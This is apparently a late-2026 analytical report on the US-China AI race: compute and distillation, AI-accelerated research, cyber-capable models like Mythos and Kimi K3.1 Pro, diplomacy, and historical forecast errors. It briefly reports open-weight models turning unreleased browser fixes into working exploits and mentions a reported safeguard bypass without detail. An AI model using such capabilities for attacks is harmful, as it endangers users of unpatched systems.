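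DeepSeek's researchers implied that distillation was worth three to six months. By the formula above, that is like multiplying a developer's compute by 1.7 to 3, a range that overlaps with Epoch AI's rough guess. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that distillation explains a large part, though not all, of why China is so close behind.

The US government has added political pressure to the American labs' technical measures against distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that distill models illicitly.

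The technical measures seem to be working. They are part of why Z.ai's GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release, and the limits on rented chips could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter the size. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute.

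Longer intervals between releases raise a lab's average lag even if each new model is as good as expected. With a release every six months, a lab's newest model is three months old on average, and with one every year it is six months old. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. The national lag would grow by less, because other Chinese labs release models in between.

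### What a change in the ratio would do

The reasonable range for the ratio of US to Chinese compute at the end of 2028 is 5 to 14. Moving from 5 to 14 adds ln 2.8 / ln 9 years, or less than six months, to China's lag if algorithms spread immediately, and 11 months if they spread as slowly as compute. Ending distillation could add three to six months, about as much as a large change in the number of chips.

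Slower growth in compute would also lengthen the lag, because the follower would need longer to reach the leader's current compute. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the yearly factor would fall from 9 to 6. A compute ratio that now produces a lag of seven months would then produce one of about eight and a half.

On these numbers, a lead of about a year by the end of 2028 is plausible if Washington enforces its rules and the labs keep blocking distillation. A two-year lead would require ideas to stop spreading as well, or American research to speed up in a way Chinese research does not.

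### Whether AI-run research would widen the lag

The best evidence on AI-run research comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance accounting for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

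The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that most of the evidence the assessors found most informative was removed. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. That figure is more relevant to the national lag because Chinese models trail the whole American frontier, not just Anthropic.

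Some analysts expect the acceleration to compound, because faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if this happens, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view but allows that bottlenecks could still appear.

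Others expect the gains to come gradually, because AI researchers still need compute to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times as much research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, which gives some idea of the limit. In April Epoch AI described the gains so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, though it expected that to change within a few years.

But even with a speed-up of only 25-fold, if American labs reached it seven months before Chinese labs, they would make almost 15 years' worth of progress at the old pace in those seven months. The AI Futures Project's compute limit is therefore a reason to expect slower progress toward the point where AI can do nearly all of the research, but not a reason to expect a small lead after that.

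The ECI gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about nine points in late 2025 to about five in July 2026, using the unofficial score for Kimi K3. If AI-run research had let American labs move at 1.4 to two times the old pace while Chinese labs did not speed up, the gap would have grown to between 12 and 17 points. Chinese labs must have sped up too, at least while they could still distil American models and rent American chips. The measured gap leaves out the stronger models that American labs had not yet released, but it is still evidence against the idea that faster research at one American company quickly leaves China behind.

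What happens by the end of 2028 depends mostly on whether Chinese labs can keep speeding up. Suppose the lag is seven months today and each country's pace changes immediately and then stays constant:

| US pace (old pace = 1) | Chinese pace | Lag at the end of 2028 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the lag halves but the capability gap stays the same, because both sides improve twice as fast. Even a short lag at the end of 2028 could therefore mean a large difference in what the models can do.

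Chinese labs also have AI systems that do research, only a few months behind the American ones, and they can use many American models too. But they have fewer chips to run them on, and they cannot distil an American lab's best model if the lab keeps it for its own research. If AI-run research continues to speed up gradually, a lag of 10 to 12 months seems more likely than one of 16. Past lags are a poor guide to the next one if the speed-up compounds, as in Cotra's extrapolation.

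## Whether a lead in models changes relations between great powers

American models led Chinese ones by about seven months in 2026, and American companies had about eight times as much compute as Chinese companies. If leads of that size change relations between great powers, some of the effects should be visible by now. So far the effects are easiest to see in America's dealings with its allies. China has conceded little because of these leads, and it has won some concessions.

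### Cyber capability and the Mythos case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a large improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the model was around seven months ahead of trend.

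Some of the publicity was overdone. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). But detecting a bug is easier than turning it into a working attack, which is mostly what Epoch AI's benchmarks measure.

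Governments soon wanted access, and the US National Security Agency got it. In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to offer the model to British banks within days. By June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

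On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company could not limit Fable 5 to American citizens, so it disabled both models for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

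ENISA learned that it would not get access after all, though some early users kept their access to Mythos Preview (The Next Web, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The EU then had to negotiate with the White House (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

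The episode showed that Washington can cut its allies off from the best American models overnight. It gave Washington no new leverage over China, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models there.

Chinese developers caught up quickly, though the first reports that they had were premature. In June, headlines said Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but they relied on a test of only one type of flaw. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent on that test, against 32 to 37 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*.

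AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag rests on broader tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated network attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

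Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performs about as well as Mythos 5, a model released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

That was faster than past trends implied. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend and Chinese models usually trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, a Chinese model should have matched it 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about six and a half months after the announcement. This assumes that Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which seems safe. Three networks are a small sample, and American labs have released stronger models since June, so the overall cyber lag may not have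 shrunk. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months in October, using Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Moonshot said it removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI's result suggests that much of the hacking skill remained. Nobody can recall the model now, and users can remove any safeguards it has.

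The Mythos head start therefore gave defenders about half a year. They used some of it well, as the record number of Firefox fixes shows. But attackers can learn from each published fix where a flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Browser users get updates within days or weeks, while hospitals and power companies often take much longer.

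There is no public evidence that the United States used Mythos to coerce China. If American agencies did use it against Chinese networks, they would have kept that secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

### Military use

The clearest case of a frontier model being used in a war is the US military's use of Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal notes that this happened even as the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon has other suppliers. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

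Iran has no frontier model, so the war should be an easy test of whether better AI produces political results. In late September, Iran was still asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and Trump was urging Xi to raise China's refined petroleum output to steady the world's supply (Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Claude may have made individual operations faster or more accurate, but the United States still asked its main rival for help.

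Evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes mostly from procurement. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek's AI, and found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mention DeepSeek. Tenders and prototypes show what the PLA wants to buy but are poor evidence of what its units can do.

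The PLA used DeepSeek's models even though they were months behind the frontier. For planning, translation or sorting images, a slightly older model that soldiers know how to use is probably more useful than a new one that they don't, much as Ding would expect. A military's relations with developers matter too. Segal regards the Chinese Communist Party's firm control over China's technology companies as a competitive advantage, whereas the Pentagon fell out with the developer of one of America's best models during a war.

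### Chips against rare earths

China's strongest leverage against American chip controls is its near-monopoly on processing rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. The two governments have been bargaining with chips and rare earths since April 2025, when Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths.

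In July 2025 Washington allowed H20 chip sales to China again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. In September Washington extended its export controls to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and in October Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. The United States suspended its September rule for a year.

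| Meeting | Chips and rare earths | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | China promises to lift rare-earth controls; US suspends its ownership rule | No agreement announced |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China promises to address shortages | Talks on guardrails |
| Washington, September 2026 | Shortages continue; two-month extension of the trade truce | Regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
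| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Disputes over chips remain open | Humans to take part in major military decisions |

China's promise on rare earths got vaguer at the May summit, where it agreed only to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium (Financial News, 2026). In September American officials were still complaining that deliveries were too low, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China was meeting its target for soybeans but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods.

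During Xi's September visit, his first to Washington in over a decade, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

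Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but he gave two versions of the pledge. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions", and the other only in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that chooses its own target would break the first version but might well comply with the second. In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

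Reports disagree about whether the US and Chinese leaders agreed to keep the trade truce after January. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they did. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, which is the better source, said they would decide at their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved.

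The compute lead may not have caused any of this. Bessent said in May that China was willing to discuss guardrails because of the American lead, and the timing fits, since Mythos had come out five weeks earlier. But in November 2024, before Mythos, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 pledge extends that agreement and binds both sides equally, so it is hard to count as a Chinese concession. China also has its own reasons to worry about AI accidents.

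The H20 deal is better evidence that chips have bargaining value. Washington traded some chips for magnets, but it gave up part of its compute lead to do so. The chips' bargaining value has also fallen. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and admitted to a "paucity of orders", because Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips.

China has had some success in influencing American policy. According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a White House review was holding up a package of arms for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion before the September summit, and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". America's lead in AI did not stop Trump from treating the sales as negotiable.

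The November rule is a clearer test. The United States tightened its chip controls days before a summit, and Xi still received Trump warmly. If China keeps supplying rare earths and the truce survives, the United States will have kept its chips and given up nothing in return. But China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, and China has little reason to act before the Miami summit.

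### Influence over other countries

The United States has gained influence in the Gulf by supplying chips. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42's break with Huawei is probably the best documented case of a government-backed company dropping a Chinese supplier to get American compute. Access to chips persuaded G42 at a time when almost anyone could use the best American models.

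India is more cautious. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of chips and minerals. But Segal includes it among the middle powers that want a strong position in some part of the AI industry to depend less on both Washington and Beijing.

The June ban gave Europeans a new reason to want that independence, because it showed governments and companies that they could lose an American model without warning, even though it lasted less than three weeks and the White House called it a last resort, according to CEPA. Private companies can have the same effect by withholding their models. In September Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing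 body*.

Britain is seeking international rules instead. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The prospects look poor. Eleven days before the announcement, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

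Open-weight models are China's main source of influence. A customer who fears that America will again cut off access to its models can download a Chinese one, such as Kimi or GLM, which neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch off. But most companies that host these models outside China run them on Nvidia chips, so some of what their customers pay goes to Nvidia.

It is hard to say which country gains influence when a Chinese model runs in an American-equipped data centre. Beijing gets a say in how the model answers political questions, and developers get used to Chinese tools, but Beijing does not get the customer's data and cannot withdraw the service. Washington could stop the host from buying more chips, but that would hurt an American industry and push the host towards Huawei. For now each country has some leverage over such customers, and neither seems to have used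 it for much.

Russia is a useful check on all these arguments because it has very little AI compute. On 19 November, Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first three-way talks between the countries' leaders. They discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, and the meeting could prove "a quickly forgotten photo op", according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Putin was there because Russia has nuclear weapons and an army in Ukraine, even though it is years behind in AI.

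### Whether a lead makes conflict less likely

Some argue that an American lead is stabilising because a country far behind will give up hope of winning a race and prefer to negotiate. Parrack argues that a secure leader can also slow down for safety. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

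A narrow lead encourages haste. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple mathematical model. Each developer has some level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a developer down, so the winner is the one with the highest capability minus caution. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution. Suppose the developers are bitter enemies who know each other's capability, and the one behind uses no caution. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then raise its caution only to 0.3 without losing its lead, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader is 0.8 ahead, the chance falls to 20 percent.

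The model is a good argument for a wide lead between developers, but a wide lead between countries is different because developers in the same country also compete with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with Moonshot, and either could lose customers to the other within weeks of falling behind. They would still have reasons to hurry even if China dropped out. An agreement among American labs might therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead over China would.

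A long lead could also tempt the weaker side to act before it falls too far behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this. It argues that a state close to superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it might either dominate them or lose control of the technology. It also argues that AI projects are easy to sabotage. A rival could hack a training run to corrupt it, or attack the project's power plants and data centres. States that expect sabotage would hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation of the great powers.

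In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticise the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. They argue that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a nuclear-armed rival that has attacked nobody, based on a guess about what is happening inside a data centre. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more sympathetic to MAIM. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues for a clearer and earlier trigger, since a state that waits for AI to start improving itself may act too late.

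Deciding what should trigger a rival to act looks harder now than it did in 2025. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less. AI-assisted research also didn't cross an obvious line on any single day, so it is hard to see when a rival should have acted.

China's motive for sabotage also seems weak at present. Roughly, a rival should act if the chance that waiting leads to a decisive defeat, multiplied by the loss from that defeat, exceeds the expected harm from acting, including the risk of war. When a Chinese lab can match a leading American model in about half a year, that chance is small. As War on the Rocks observed, Beijing shows few public signs of fearing an AGI breakthrough.

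A longer lead would raise p. Anthropic's preferred outcome, a lead of one to two years that keeps growing, would give China the most reason to sabotage American data centres or move against Taiwan. The calm of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that such a lead would be stable. I put more weight on the warning about a growing lead than on MAIM as a working system of deterrence, because MAIM works only if both governments read each other correctly, whereas one frightened government is enough for the warning to come true.

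### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

- By 31 March 2027, see whether the trade truce is still in force alongside the November chip rule, with Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States no lower than a year earlier. If so, Washington can probably protect its compute lead without paying for it. If it loosens the rule soon after a new Chinese restriction, Beijing has the stronger hand.
- By 31 December 2027, the two governments may publish a common text on human control of military AI, or confirm that they have used the incident channel. Without either, the agreements of 2026 are little more than statements to the press.
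- Also by the end of 2027, Washington may again bar foreigners from an American model. A second ban would push allies towards open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Regular early access for ENISA and AISI would bind them more closely to the United States.
- On 30 June 2028, check whether any Chinese model has matched the best American cyber model of June 2027 in government tests. If none has, defenders and American agencies will have had a full year's head start, about twice what Mythos gave them.
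- By 31 December 2028, an official inquiry, or matching accounts from both sides, might credit the outcome of a military or cyber operation to a model that the losing side could not equal. That would be the strongest evidence yet that a lead in models produces power directly.
- By the same date, a G20 government other than China's might run its main AI services on Huawei chips. Several such governments would mean that American chip exports were losing their hold, even if American models were still the best.

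## How forecasts of earlier technology rivalries turned out

American analysts have often forecast what a rival would achieve in a new technology, and the older forecasts can now be checked against what happened. The best-documented ones concern the first Soviet atomic bomb, Soviet long-range missiles, Japan's Fifth Generation computers and Japan's challenge to American chipmakers. Analysts expected the Soviet bomb about four years later than it came. In the other three cases they greatly overestimated the rival, so assuming that rivals are stronger than they look would have made most of the errors worse.

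### The Soviet bomb

In its first estimate, in October 1946, the CIA said the Soviet Union would probably have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that two more years of analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the analysts called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, they gave the 1953 date again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

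The forecast depended mainly on uranium. High-grade ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent. Britain and the United States had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of processing equipment, and the analysts thought this was working. Atomic Archive's text of *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* also mentions a report that Soviet leaders had been disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

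The analysts based their forecast on the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one about five months before that. They had spies in the American programme and captured German scientists, and they knew for certain that a bomb would work.

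The analysts also had good evidence that uranium was no longer limiting the Soviets. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, was useful only for producing uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium. But the analysts trusted their estimate of Soviet ore reserves, based on prewar geological surveys, and concluded that the Soviets could not support a programme of that size. In fact, the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

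Soviet secrecy explains why the analysts started with the wrong figure for uranium, but not why they kept it. Some other forecasts were even worse. War on the Rocks notes that Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to take 20 years because he doubted their industry could support the work. Truman thought they would never build a bomb. British intelligence, which also based its forecast on the uranium shortage, predicted January 1951 and was off by less than a year and a half.

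Forecasts based on Soviet uranium supplies are the closest precedent for current forecasts about chips, because both involve a scarce input that the United States and its allies tried to keep from a rival. The analysts were right that good uranium ore was scarce in the Soviet Union, but wrong that the scarcity would determine how quickly the Soviet program advanced. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory is better documented than the Soviet uranium shortage was, but forecasters who rely on it should still decide in advance what evidence would show that the shortage had ended.

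### The missile gap

Two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, American intelligence agencies forecast in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviets would have their first ten intercontinental missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The agencies had defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles, a definition they called arbitrary. When the Soviets tested fewer missiles than expected, the agencies delayed the date for the first ten by six months but still expected 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962 (CIA, 1959).

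*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the later forecasts of Soviet missile launchers with the actual numbers. An estimate approved in February 1960 predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, at least 35 times the four that the Soviet Union had by then.

Successive estimates for mid-1963, when the Soviets actually had 91 launchers, show when the forecasts improved:

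| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350 to 450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150 to 300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75 to 125 | 250 |

The early forecasts were in effect estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. In February 1960 the low figures were based on the output of one missile plant and the high figures on the output of two. But the Soviets had decided not to deploy many of their first missiles and to wait for a better model, because the first ones were large, hard to handle and used fuel that could not stay on board for long. American analysts did not know this and saw that tests of the first missile were continuing, so they assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

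The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had begun mass production of intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Yet the CIA's own analysts calculated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no sign of them. American spy planes had not covered much of the country, which explained why the analysts had seen no launch sites, but they could not explain why so large an effort had left so few other traces.

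Institutional interest made the forecasts worse. The Air Force, whose bombers and missiles competed for money with the other services' weapons, gave the highest number every time. In the August 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy gave the lowest figure, 200 missiles by mid-1963, which was still more than double the true number. The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Companies that make forecasts about Chinese AI, such as Anthropic and Nvidia, also have institutional interests.

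Better evidence then fixed the forecast very quickly. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. The estimate of September 1961, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), replaced assumptions about factories with a count of launch sites. For the high figure, the analysts assumed that the Soviets had 25 launchers, were building eight sites with eight launchers each, and would soon start four more:

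25 + (8 + 4) × 8 = 121

They reached the low figure of 74 by assuming ten launchers, six sites under construction and two more sites to come. They rounded the low and high figures to a range of 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the true figure was near the middle.

The June 1961 forecast looked 24 months ahead and the September one 21, so the shorter horizon can't explain much of the improvement. The forecast improved because analysts could now see what the Soviets were building, and a launch site took about a year and a half or more to finish. Compute forecasts based on data centres under construction work the same way and should be similarly reliable, as long as analysts can see the sites and know which chips will go into them. In China, it is harder to find out which chips a site will use than to see the site itself.

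### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could understand speech, converse, learn and reason. It planned to spend about $450 million and expected industry to match or double that. In *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) warned that even partial success would give Japan "a position of distant leadership" in the world's information business. Edward Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis.

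They mostly described Japan's plan and then treated its goals as likely results. They thought Japan was likely to succeed because it had correctly foreseen an economy based on knowledge, had a national passion for learning and badly needed higher productivity. These are reasons to want such computers, but they are little evidence that anyone knew how to build them.

John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, saw the problem at the time. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he had little doubt that the project could build parallel machines that ran logic programs, which was straightforward engineering. But giving them common sense required scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule. When he visited the project and asked about this work, he was told that "no-one" was working on common sense.

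That is roughly how Japan's Fifth Generation project turned out. In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), Feigenbaum reported that the machines reached the planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences a second, but that the applications were only demonstrations. The manufacturers lost interest because there were few programs that customers wanted and because the project relied on Prolog, a language outside the mainstream. In June 1992 the government offered to give the software away, according to a New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

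The project had less money than its planners announced. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54 billion yen, or $417 million. The original $450 million was worth nearly 100 billion yen at the 1981 exchange rate of about 220 yen to the dollar, so the two dollar figures are close only because the yen later rose so much. More money might have produced more machines, but it seems unlikely to have produced the missing discoveries.

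The project was only a partial failure. Most foreign researchers considered its vision a great success and its lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure, according to *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992). Japanese companies also did well with ordinary expert systems. A panel chaired by Feigenbaum found that they had caught up with American companies in applying them, although the United States still led in basic research (Stanford University News Service, *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*). One maker of modular houses invested about $3.5 million and estimated that it saved $8 million a year. Japan had become good at using AI but did not gain the leadership that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had forecast.

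McCarthy's distinction is useful for judging China's plans. Meeting a target for the number of chips or data centres depends mostly on engineering and money. Meeting a target such as a fully "intelligent" economy by 2035 also depends on research results and the choices of millions of customers, so the plan is much weaker evidence of the outcome.

### The end of the American chip industry

The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) warned the Pentagon that leadership in semiconductor technology would "soon reside abroad". The board reasoned that American forces relied on superior technology, which relied on electronics, which relied on semiconductors. It added that leadership in semiconductors required high-volume production for the commercial market, and that Japan was winning that market.

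Between 1975 and 1986, American companies that sold chips to others saw their share of the world market fall from nearly 60 percent to an estimated 45 percent or less, while Japan's share rose from 20 percent to slightly over 45. In dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip in computers, the American share fell from almost 100 percent to under 5. The board thought the rest of the industry followed DRAM and expected production of other chips to move abroad as well.

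Mehuron (1994), in *The Tide Turns in the Chip War*, reports that American companies regained the lead in chipmaking equipment in 1991 and in chip sales in 1992. In 1993 the American share of chip sales was 15 percent higher than a 1987 government projection, and Japan's was 12.5 percent lower. Mehuron considered this an unusually large error, even for a straight-line projection.

But the straight line was right about memory. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *Strategy and Circumstance*, give the highest share that each country reached in successive generations of DRAM:

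| DRAM generation | United States (%) | Japan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 95 | 5 |
| 16 kilobit | 59 | 41 |
| 64 kilobit | 29 | 71 |
| 256 kilobit | 8 | 92 |
| 1 megabit | 4 | 96 |
| 4 megabit | 2 | 98 |

American companies kept losing ground in DRAM after the board's report, but the board was wrong to extend that trend to the rest of the industry. It expected the American lead in microprocessors and custom logic chips to shrink too. Instead, personal computers became the largest market for chips, and American companies such as Intel and Microsoft drove PC technology (Los Angeles Times, 1995). A decade earlier, Intel had been so weak that it needed $250 million from IBM to survive.

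Experts also misjudged which features of the American semiconductor industry were weaknesses. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the industry too "fragmented". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, having many small, specialised companies later helped it recover. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that American companies succeeded mostly by using strengths they already had, and that luck mattered at least as much as strategy.

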